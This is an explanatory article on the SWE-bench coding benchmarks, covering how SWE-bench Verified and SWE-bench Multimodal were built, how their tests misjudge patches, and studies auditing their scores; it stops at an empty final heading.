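# SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and the dispute over what SWE-bench scores mean

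## What is SWE-bench, and how was its human-checked version made?

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write code. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. In each task, the system must fix a real bug or add a feature in open-source software. A group based mainly at Princeton University published it in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Two follow-ups appeared in 2024. SWE-bench Verified ("Verified") consists of 500 of the original tasks that passed a check by human programmers. SWE-bench Multimodal is a separate set of JavaScript tasks that involve images or video. Verified became a standard figure in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

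The 2023 paper has seven authors. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, who contributed equally, are listed first, and Karthik Narasimhan, a senior author, is listed last. Verified was a joint project with OpenAI, and the SWE-bench website also describes it that way. Jimenez and Yang are among the sixteen people who signed OpenAI's announcement in August 2024. Narasimhan did not sign it, but the signatories thank him and his co-authors for the original benchmark.

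### From a pull request to a task

GitHub is a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes an *issue*, a short public report. A developer may answer with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code. It usually comes with tests, small programs that run the software and check that it behaves as it should. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the project's code.

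In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this public record into tasks, mostly automatically. They collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 projects, which include the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed a test file, which left 11,407 candidates. Then they ran each candidate's tests on the code before and after the developers' fix. They kept a candidate only if everything installed and ran, and if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left the 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

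Sometimes a developer's fix adds a new function and the tests call it by name, but nobody could guess that name from the issue alone. To avoid this unfairness, Jimenez and colleagues also dropped every task whose tests, run on the code before the fix, stopped with the kind of error that a missing name produces.

The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's complete code as it stood before the fix. The issue text averages 195 words, and the code averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The system does not see the tests or the developers' own fix, called the gold patch. It has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The gold patches change 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

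Two lists of hidden tests then determine the result. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether a model's patch fixes the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check that the model's patch has broken nothing else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The score, or resolve rate, is the share of tasks resolved. In the 2023 experiments, a simple search program chose which files to show the model, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks.

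The rule is objective and easy to apply, but the developers wrote the tests to confirm a fix they already had. SWE-bench uses them to judge fixes by a system that was given neither the tests nor the discussion that shaped them.

### Why OpenAI wanted a new version

OpenAI took up SWE-bench because of its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for tracking whether its models are becoming capable of catastrophic harm. One risk it tracked was "model autonomy", and the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of the medium level. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI committed to deploying only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to developing further only those that scored high or below. A benchmark that underestimates models' abilities could lead OpenAI to put a model in too low a risk category.

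OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) argues that SWE-bench had this bias, and gives three causes. Many tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, so they could reject correct solutions. Many issues were underspecified, so a reader could not determine from the text what the tests required. The software environments were also hard to set up reliably, so tests could fail regardless of the patch. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of these problems.

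The task scikit-learn-14520 shows how bad a mismatch could get. A user reported that a method of `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns text documents into numbers, accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it, because a line further down always sets `copy=False`. The user linked to the two lines and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?", but didn't say what should happen. The obvious fix is to make the method obey the argument.

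In the pull request discussion, the scikit-learn developers decided instead to retire the argument. Their test checks that setting `copy=True` produces a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard notice that a feature is being phased out. The warning must also say that the argument is unused, that it was deprecated in version 0.22 and that support for it will end in version 0.24. A system fails this test if it makes `copy` work, or if it guesses the developers' plan but words the warning differently. The 2023 filter for unguessable names could not catch the problem, because the test calls only functions that already existed and fails on the old code only because no warning appears.

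*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a milder form of the same fault in a Django task, django-15869. There the issue does include a request to deprecate a feature, so a competent programmer would know to add a warning. But the test again passes only if the warning matches the developers' exact message, which isn't in the issue.

### The annotation campaign

OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entrance test for the developers. The developers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to get to know each one.

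For each task, an annotator read the issue, the gold patch and the tests. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told annotators to judge the issue only on the text the AI system would get, without following links or reading the discussion below the issue. The annotator then gave two labels from 0 to 3 and wrote a reason for each.

| Label | Is the issue clear enough? | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
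|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | The tests cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some blanks, but one sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass; some unusual ones may not |
| 2 | Vague; unclear what success would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

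The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as a worked example, with a score of 2 for its issue and 3 for its tests. Annotators also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write the fix and could flag any other major problem in their own words.

Three annotators labelled each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels. It removed every task with a 2 or a 3 on either scale, even if only one annotator had given that label, along with every task flagged for another major issue.

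Suppose, for illustration, that each annotator wrongly objects to one sound task in ten and notices seven real defects in ten. If the three judge independently, this rule throws out 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the sound tasks and lets through 0.3³, or less than 3%, of the defective ones. OpenAI openly accepted this trade-off and called the filter likely to be "overzealous". But three people who read the same page can overlook the same mismatch, so their judgments may not be independent. OpenAI's 2026 audit found that some of the 500 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions.

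The annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Based on these and other flags, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. Since the first two figures add up to 99.4%, at least 31.1% of all tasks must have been flagged for both faults, or about four in five of those with an underspecified issue. This overlap is expected, because when an issue leaves a choice open, the tests may accept only one option. The two faults also occur separately. Using OpenAI's published labels, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) found 112 removed tasks where all three annotators faulted the tests but rated the issue as clear and recorded no other major problem.

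These percentages are better read as an upper range for SWE-bench because of the one-objection rule. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, a paper from Zhejiang University, reused the same labels but kept only tasks on which the annotators agreed, then removed typical annotation errors by hand. This left 1,076 tasks for the question of clarity and 833 for the question of tests. The fairness of tests seems to have been harder to judge than clarity, and it also accounted for the most removed tasks.

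### The final 500

Removing 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks left about 539. OpenAI included as many as it could of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour, then filled the rest of the set at random from the remaining tasks. Only about 40 tasks that passed the check were left out, so chance had a small effect on the selection.

Of the 500 tasks, 196 have an estimate below 15 minutes, 259 fall between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 are above an hour. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, count three above four hours. They also mention a check on these estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, whose engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks. Four tasks are too few to recalibrate the scale, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code,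 but the estimates are probably more reliable for ranking the tasks than for predicting how long each one takes.

The check was meant to filter out unfair tasks, but harder tasks passed it much less often than easier ones. About 377 of the 1,699 sampled tasks (22%) were estimated to take more than an hour. If OpenAI kept every task that passed, only about one in eight of these got through, compared with more than one in three of the shorter tasks. The reason may be that a large change gives the tests more behaviour to check, and an issue of ordinary length is less likely to mention all of it.

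To make the test environments more reliable, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to build new grading software that runs each task in a Docker container, a sealed package with the exact libraries the task needs. This helped, but some tasks remained unreliable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 16 of the 500 tasks as unreliable on Epoch's machines, for instance because their tests need network access, and OpenAI scored GPT-5 on only 477. The SWE-bench team has since repaired many such tasks, and Anthropic's later models were tested on all 500.

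### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

OpenAI then tested GPT-4o, its leading general model at the time, on the new set. It used several scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. With the best one, Agentless, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified, against 16% of the original SWE-bench. Scores depend a good deal on the scaffold. Brand and Denain put GPT-4o at 23% on Verified with another one, SWE-agent. But the 16% and 33.2% scores both used Agentless, so something about the tasks must explain most of the rise.

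OpenAI took this as confirmation that SWE-bench had underestimated its models. Verified also has a smaller share of long tasks, but that explains less than three of the seventeen points GPT-4o gained. If GPT-4o resolved none of the original tasks that take more than an hour, its 16% score would mean it resolved 20.6% of the shorter ones, which made up 77.8% of the total. Shorter tasks make up 91% of Verified, so the same rate would give a score of 18.7%. Some of the remaining gain could still come from a shift towards the very quickest fixes within the shorter group.

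OpenAI therefore compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty. If only the mix of difficulties had changed, the resolve rate within each band would have stayed the same. This appears to be the case for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that the Princeton group had chosen to be more self-contained. But with Verified, the rates within the bands rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain most of the tasks. OpenAI averaged these rates over all its scaffolds and ran each scaffold once.

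The comparison rules out a change in the mix of easy and hard tasks as the whole explanation, at least as far as the time estimates capture difficulty. It doesn't establish that the removed tasks were impossible. When an issue was too ambiguous to solve, the instructions let annotators estimate the time as though someone had already clarified it, so the estimate could leave out the effort of working out what the user wants. A vague task that a good engineer could still solve after studying the code might be in the "under 15 minutes" band. Removing it would raise the score in that band, just as removing an impossible task would.

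A rough calculation suggests that the filter removed both sorts. GPT-4o originally scored 16% on SWE-bench. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the filter, then the 31.7% of SWE-bench that passed contributed about 10.5 points of that score. The other 5.5 points would then have come from tasks that OpenAI's filter would remove, of which GPT-4o resolved about 8%. Most of the removed tasks may well have been hopeless for it, but about a third of its successes on the original benchmark were on tasks that the filter would remove.

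So the doubling comes partly from the correction that OpenAI intended and partly from a move to clearer assignments. Brand and Denain argue that fair grading requires selecting clear issues with well-defined solutions, but that this also leaves out the messier requests that most engineers deal with.

### What the annotators did not check

The campaign checked much more thoroughly for reasons a good patch might fail than for reasons a bad one might pass. The instructions' section on tests is headed "False Negatives" and had annotators judge whether all reasonable solutions would succeed. Annotators had no separate scale for weak tests, which accept wrong or incomplete patches. They could report these under "other issues", where OpenAI gives easily gamed tests as an example, but they didn't have to look for them on every task.

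The annotation questions also didn't cover whether the issue gives away the answer. Some users include a proposed fix in their report, which can only help the issue's clarity rating. Brand and Denain consider such suggestions a normal feature of real bug reports, not a flaw in the benchmark, but they advise readers to keep them in mind when interpreting scores.

Annotators could not check for contamination, a model's exposure to the tasks or their solutions during training, because it depends on the model and not on the task. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the 2024 announcement, writing that the tasks come from public GitHub pages and that large models trained on internet text "are likely to be contaminated". It published no test for contamination at the time. It ran one in 2026, and the results contributed to its decision to stop reporting Verified scores.

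## Does skill at fixing Python bugs carry over to visual software?

Verified dropped many unfair tasks from SWE-bench but kept its 12 Python projects, so a high score on either set did not show how well a system would do on other kinds of software. Four of SWE-bench's seven creators, including Narasimhan, raised this objection in October 2024. In *SWE-bench Multimodal*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) point out that the SWE-bench projects are all Python packages with a similar layout, and that only 5.6% of the tasks contain an image. Much everyday programming concerns what appears on a screen, such as web pages, charts and maps, and most of that code is in JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. The team built Multimodal to test whether systems that did well on SWE-bench could also handle this work.

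### From 135,000 pull requests to 619 tasks

The team searched GitHub for JavaScript projects with at least 5,000 stars (a star is a user's public bookmark) and 500 pull requests. It picked 17 by hand, including the charting library Chart.js, the map library OpenLayers, and Carbon, a set of ready-made user interface parts. These projects had about 135,000 pull requests. The team kept the 1,478 that resolved an issue and had a working link to an image or video in the issue text or the tests.

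The team could install the software and run the tests for only 679 of these, fewer than half. Setting up each project's environment took an average of ten hours of manual work. The team then ran each task's tests ten times and discarded tests that gave different results for the same patch, which left 643 tasks. Finally, the team read every task and removed 24 as impossible.

The remaining 619 consist of 517 test tasks from 12 projects and 102 development tasks from the other five. The total in the paper's abstract is 617, probably because it includes only 100 development tasks, the number given in one of the appendices.

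This last check was much more lenient than the one behind Verified, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Multimodal looked only for tasks that nobody could solve, and removed under 4%. Some of its remaining tasks probably have the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench, so a low score doesn't only reflect a lack of skill.

SWE-bench Multimodal uses the same format and scoring rule as SWE-bench, but its tests check less thoroughly for new damage. The median test task has five pass-to-pass tests, compared with 51 in SWE-bench. For several projects, including OpenLayers, the median is zero. The counts are low partly because the team ran only specific test files for most projects, usually the ones that the pull request had changed. Some projects also report one result per file, however many tests the file contains.

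### How much do the images matter?

The issue texts contain 862 images. Nearly half are screenshots of websites, and most of the others show code, diagrams or error messages. Seventy tasks include a video, which suits bugs that appear only when a user drags something or zooms in. In 67 of the Carbon tasks, the user supplied one picture of the actual result and one of the expected result. Pictures can also replace written description, as in the tasks from Next, Alibaba's library of interface components, where the median issue text is 14 words.

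In 69 tasks, all from Chart.js and OpenLayers, the tests also draw the chart or map in a browser, take a screenshot and compare it pixel by pixel with a reference image. Different browsers draw the same page slightly differently, so the libraries developers use for such comparisons can tolerate small deviations and ignore parts of the page. These tests can catch purely visual faults, such as a misplaced label, that ordinary tests would miss.

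SWE-bench Multimodal also judges that a programmer would need the images to solve 83.5% of the 557 tasks that have images in the issue. That is about 465 tasks, or three quarters of the whole set.

Yang and colleagues then tested this on the development tasks by withholding the images from two systems, each with two models. Every score fell, but only by two or three percentage points. The best combination dropped from 16% to 13%. They call the decrease significant, but with about 100 tasks it amounts to two or three tasks per system.

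The drop was larger on tasks where the authors had labelled the images necessary. Without images, the best combination's score fell from 17.6% to 8.8% on those tasks but rose from 11.1% to 22.2% on tasks where the images were labelled unnecessary. These percentages fit a fall from 12 to 6 out of 68 tasks and a rise from 3 to 6 out of 27, so the pattern depends on only a few tasks. If the model solved about six "necessary" tasks without seeing the images, "very helpful" would be a more accurate label. A small drop also doesn't show that the images hold little information, since the 2024 models may have used them poorly.

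### Why Python scaffolds failed

Yang and colleagues wanted to test the four best open-source systems from the SWE-bench leaderboard. Only SWE-agent, which members of the same group had built, worked after minor changes. SWE-agent gives the model a command line and some editing tools and lets it decide what to do at each step.

The other three, Agentless, AutoCodeRover and Moatless, follow a fixed procedure that starts by locating the bug. To do this they use a parser, a program that breaks source code into a tree of parts such as classes and functions. Their parsers, and the steps that use the trees, were designed around Python. Many of AutoCodeRover's tools also relied on prior knowledge of the projects in SWE-bench. The team concluded that adapting AutoCodeRover or Moatless would take too much work and produce a substantially different system, so it tested neither.

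Agentless condenses a project into an outline, has the model choose which files to fix, generates several patches and submits the most common one. The unmodified version resolved none of Multimodal's development tasks. Replacing its Python parser with a standard JavaScript one still gave 0%, because Agentless was designed for syntax trees structured like those of Python code. The team then spent 15 hours writing a new parser that worked with the rest of the system.

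Even this version, Agentless JS, missed code written in styles that are common in JavaScript. One task concerns a bug in `Tab`, a component of the interface library Grommet. The developers had defined `Tab` by assigning it an arrow function, a compact JavaScript notation for functions. Agentless JS looked for definitions in a more Python-like style and did not recognise `Tab` as a component, so the model wrote a new one. The developers had fixed the bug with a small change to the existing code. GPT-4o correctly identified `Tab` as the source of the bug when the team showed it the raw code, so in this case the scaffold had kept the model from finding the bug.

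### The 2024 results

The team ran five systems on the 517 test tasks: three versions of SWE-agent, Agentless JS and a baseline that uses keyword search to choose which files the model sees. The base version of SWE-agent was designed for Python and adapted so the model could view images. SWE-agent JS added a check for errors in JavaScript edits. SWE-agent M also had a web browser and tools for taking screenshots and viewing images.

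| System | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent Base | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| SWE-agent JS | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent M | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| Agentless JS | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Keyword search | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The best score, 12.2%, corresponds to 63 tasks. At the time, the top system on SWE-bench Lite scored 43%.

The choice of scaffold made a large difference. On Verified, GPT-4o had scored 33.2% with Agentless and 23% with SWE-agent. On Multimodal, its score was about half as high with SWE-agent and more than 90% lower with Agentless, so SWE-agent came out ahead. Harder tasks could explain why both scores fell, but probably not why one fell so much further.

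Yang and colleagues conclude that systems that generalise will let the model explore and edit the code itself, rather than confine it to particular steps in a hand-built procedure. The reversal and the Grommet case support this, but the comparison has weaknesses. The team tested its own system, SWE-agent, against a version of Agentless that it had ported itself, although it had consulted one of Agentless's creators. SWE-agent also cost far more to run ($1.52 per task for the base version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against $0.42 for Agentless JS), so some of its advantage may come from giving the model more attempts to look around and correct itself.

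The keyword-search baseline also complicates the conclusion. It allows no exploration, yet with GPT-4o it resolved almost twice as many tasks as Agentless JS. Its Python-specific view of the code may therefore have hurt Agentless more than its fixed procedure did. The results more firmly support a narrower claim, that a scaffold that uses assumptions about one language to filter what the model can see is likely to do badly on another.

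The extra tools in SWE-agent JS and SWE-agent M brought almost no benefit on the test tasks. The largest gain over the base version was 0.2 percentage points, or one task, while GPT-4o lost nearly three points with the JavaScript version. This suggests that the base version generalizes well, but it also means that the 2024 models gained little from being able to look at their own work. On the development tasks, GPT-4o used the browser tools to take screenshots in 38.3% of its attempts, averaging 7.5 screenshots each. With this extra work, almost three times as many attempts hit the spending limit. Of the attempts GPT-4o finished within the limit, 19.6% were correct, compared with 10.4% when it had neither the tools nor the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such improvement.

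### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a Multimodal score of 59.0%, averaged over five runs that ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 27.1%, according to the hugobowne site's summary of the card.

Scores then stayed at about the same level. jc-aiwiki, which summarises Anthropic's June card, lists 54.9% for Claude Mythos 5. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multimodal* lists 59.4% for Claude Opus 5, released in July.

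The 59.0% isn't comparable with the 12.2% from 2024, because Anthropic ran its model on the public development tasks rather than the 517 test tasks. It also left out one task that didn't work on its machines and ignored ten unreliable pass-to-pass tests. Anthropic describes the same setup in the card for Opus 5. A closer comparison is the 16% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the development tasks in 2024 with SWE-agent JS. The scaffolds still differ, and the solutions to these tasks have been public for longer, but one excluded task and a few ignored tests can't explain a rise from 16% to 59%. The differences between the three 2026 models are too small to rank them on about 100 tasks.

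Most of Mythos Preview's skill at fixing Python bugs seems to carry over to other programming languages. It scored 93.9% on Verified and 87.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Its score on Multimodal was about 35 points below its score on Verified, so something other than the change of language seems to make the Multimodal tasks difficult.

The images could explain the gap. *Seeing is Fixing*, a 2025 paper on a repair system for visual bugs called GUIRepair, attributes earlier systems' difficulties to their limited ability to interpret and use visual information. But the tasks also take longer. The SWE-bench Multimodal paper estimates that 44% would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 9% in Verified. The developers' fix stays within a single file in 40% of the tasks, compared with 83% in SWE-bench. The more lenient human check may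 also have left more tasks whose tests reject good solutions. Repeating the 2024 experiment without images on a current model would help to show how much of the gap comes from the images.

### Why the test set stayed private

Anyone can download the development tasks with their solutions and tests, but the SWE-bench team grades the 517 test tasks itself. A likely reason is that developers had often tuned their systems on SWE-bench's test tasks, as Yang and colleagues observe in an appendix to the paper. Such tuning can raise a score without making the system better at new tasks. For Multimodal, the team matched each development project with a similar project in the test set and asked developers to tune only on the development tasks.

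According to SWE-bench's guide to its datasets, the gold patch and test fields are empty in the public data for the test tasks. Developers submit their patches to the team's grading service. SWE-bench's *Submit to Multimodal Leaderboard* explains that, "to prevent abuse", each user has a quota that renews every 30 days. The quota makes it harder to improve a score by trial and error.

Private grading doesn't keep the answers secret, since the original pull requests are still on GitHub and a model could have been trained on them. It also prevents outsiders from examining the tests as OpenAI did for SWE-bench, so they can't easily tell how many of the unresolved tasks are unfair.

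In April 2026 Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench and co-author of the Multimodal paper, wrote on Hacker News that the team would open-source Multimodal "in the next month". He also said that scores on it still had room to rise. There is no sign that the release took place. SWE-bench's dataset guide still describes the solution and test fields as empty, and the news list on its home page, last updated in May 2026, doesn't mention a release. The home page lists Multimodal with 480 tasks instead of 517, without explanation. If the team has dropped 37 tasks, newer leaderboard scores may not be directly comparable with those from 2024.

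## Do the issues and tests judge solutions correctly?

Verified's issues, tests and gold patches are all public, so outsiders can check its grading in a way they can't for Multimodal. Several groups have done so and found that some tests reject correct patches, usually because the tests require something the issue leaves out, which lowers scores. They also found that other tests accept wrong patches and that some issues contain the solution, both of which raise scores. These errors partly offset each other in a system's total score, but some individual tasks are still judged wrongly.

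### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or issue text of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they were too wide, meaning they checked for behaviour the issue didn't specify. Another 5.1% had other faults.

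The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user noticed that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable should hold. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch reads the type hints correctly but has no function with that name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

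SWE-bench's 2023 filter for unguessable names should have caught this task. The three annotators missed it too.

The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, zero is a solution because 0⁵ and 289 are both divisible by 17. Fixing this only requires handling one special case. But the developers' pull request resolved three issues, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the task includes the text of only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported issue but failed the tests for the other two.

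### How many tasks are flawed?

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 kept failing them, and unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks in Verified. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362 tasks. This kind of fault should be rarer among tasks that o3 solved reliably, but it won't be absent, because a model can pass an unfair test if it guesses or remembers the missing detail.

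In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 of those 40, or 35%, to be invalid. Applied to all 85 tasks, that rate gives about 6% of Verified. They reached 10% by also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved.

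The 10% figure implies about 143 hard tasks, almost the same number as OpenAI audited, so the two estimates seem to differ mainly in how many of the hard tasks the reviewers faulted. Chance could explain some of the gap, since 40 tasks is a small sample. Leniency probably doesn't explain it, because Brand and Denain deliberately judged strictly to get an upper bound. For example, they rejected one task because its issue mentions negative hours while its tests also cover negative minutes. But OpenAI had at least six people look at each task, which gave them more chances to notice a requirement missing from the text. OpenAI's estimate of one task in six is probably better because it is based on much more checking.

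Verified would cover a narrow range of work even with perfect grading. Brand and Denain found that the developers' fix changes an average of five lines in tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, 14 lines in those estimated to take up to an hour, and 50 lines in those estimated to take between one and four hours. They cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, and the five largest projects supply over 80%. This concentration also makes the score sensitive to an error in grading a single project.

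### Solutions in the issue text

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), an early study of undeserved passes, Aleithan and colleagues examined the tasks that SWE-agent with GPT-4, then at the top of the leaderboard, had resolved on the original SWE-bench. They compared its patches with the gold patches. In 32.67% of the successes, they found the solution in the issue or its comments. In another 31.08%, they judged the tests too weak to show that the patch was correct. Removing the suspicious fixes lowered the system's score from 12.47% to 3.97% on SWE-bench, and from 22.4% to 10.0% on Verified.

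These figures probably overstate the problem. A commenter on Hacker News objected that the study, *Some critical issues with the SWE-bench dataset*, treats the comments below an issue as part of what the model sees. The dataset stores early comments in a field called `hints_text`, but the commenter quoted the SWE-bench authors as saying that systems on the leaderboard may not use this field "in any manner". A solution that appears only in the comments couldn't have helped a system that followed this rule. The commenter doesn't say which author wrote the quoted statement, and it reads as guidance for leaderboard entrants, not as a reply to the study.

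Another commenter, comex, found errors in the study's worked examples. Aleithan and colleagues had called one AI patch incomplete because it lacked certain lines, but those lines were already in the file and the developers had only indented them. They had also said two patches produced different outputs when both did the same thing. But comex confirmed that the text of sympy-16766 contains the solution, so some leakage is real, though the study doesn't reliably show how much.

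### Wrong patches that pass

Later studies relied less on reading patches and more on running them. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for tasks in Verified and SWE-bench Lite. They ran these tests on the gold patch and on AI patches that had passed the official tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers determined whether the official tests had missed something.

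One such task, seaborn-3010, is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. A patch from an IBM system passes the official test, in which both x and y have missing values. It stops with an error in the extra test, in which only x has missing values, because it drops them from each list separately and the lists end up with different lengths.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 584 AI patches that had passed the tests for these tasks, 92 were wrong. They also found a fault in the grading software, which reads test results from a log. In Django's logs, the entry for one test sometimes spans two lines, and the software recorded a description such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting such errors changed the test lists of 271 Verified tasks, most of them from Django and SymPy, and exposed 79 patches that should have failed.

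Counting overlaps once, the two problems accounted for 169 wrong patches across 45 systems, which lowered scores by an average of less than one percentage point. The leading system, from Amazon, dropped from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up. The count of wrong patches is a minimum, because the method works only on tasks that at least one system has passed and depends on GPT-4o generating the right test. The SWE-bench team is not known to have replied publicly to UTBoost.

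Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a gap that would be easier to close. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something else and still pass. They ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches that three systems had written for Verified tasks. They found that 68 (7.8%) broke something, and the systems' scores fell by 4.5 points on average.

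Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a small OpenAI model to write tests on which the AI patch and the gold patch give different results. It found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct.

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating an ordinary point failed with the error that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The AI system's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would also accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

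Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the other 51 patches were correct, because the issues don't specify which behaviour is right. Counting only the clear errors, they estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong and that this inflates the three systems' scores by about six points.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), led by UTBoost's first author, Boxi Yu, reports a much larger effect. Yu and colleagues first had language models write tests for code near the fix that the official tests never run. Then they had models write subtly faulty versions of the gold patch, picked out those that still passed, and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems that had passed the official tests, or about one in five. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the highest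 dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of these rejections may be unfair. The main example in *SWE-ABS* is django-10973, a task to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five AI patches don't, and they fail the new test because its password is a number. The issue, as summarised in the study, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's auditors might have called this test too wide.

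Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having models loosen any test tied to details of the gold patch, and by checking the tests against variants that the models judged equivalent to it. But the gold patch still sets the standard for what counts as correct. Brand and Denain warn that tests which only the gold patch can pass make a task harder, or even impossible. The 51 undecided patches in Wang and colleagues' sample suggest that this problem is common, since any test that separated them into right and wrong would have to enforce a choice that the issue leaves open. The six-point estimate is therefore safer than the 14.6-point one, though it treats every undecided patch as correct and so may be too low.

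### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

When an issue leaves a choice open, the project's maintainers can still say whether they would accept the result. In March 2026 METR reported a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The patches covered 95 Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR asked the maintainers to review them much as they would any pull request, and didn't tell them which ones came from an AI.

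Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 gold patches that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 points lower on average than the models' test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

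The maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't fix the bug and some because they broke other code. They rejected others only for poor quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions, so the rejection rate overstates how many passing patches fail to fix the bug. Part of the gap comes from this quality requirement, which SWE-bench doesn't grade.

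METR also warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks. They may also have recognised some gold patches, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too wide. None of the three projects is Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified's tasks.

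The study also includes a small check for the opposite error, where tests reject valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and it measured something different from OpenAI's audit, whose results look far less favourable to the tests. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had actually done so. The two can differ because an unfair test does no harm when the model's patch is wrong anyway.

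### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

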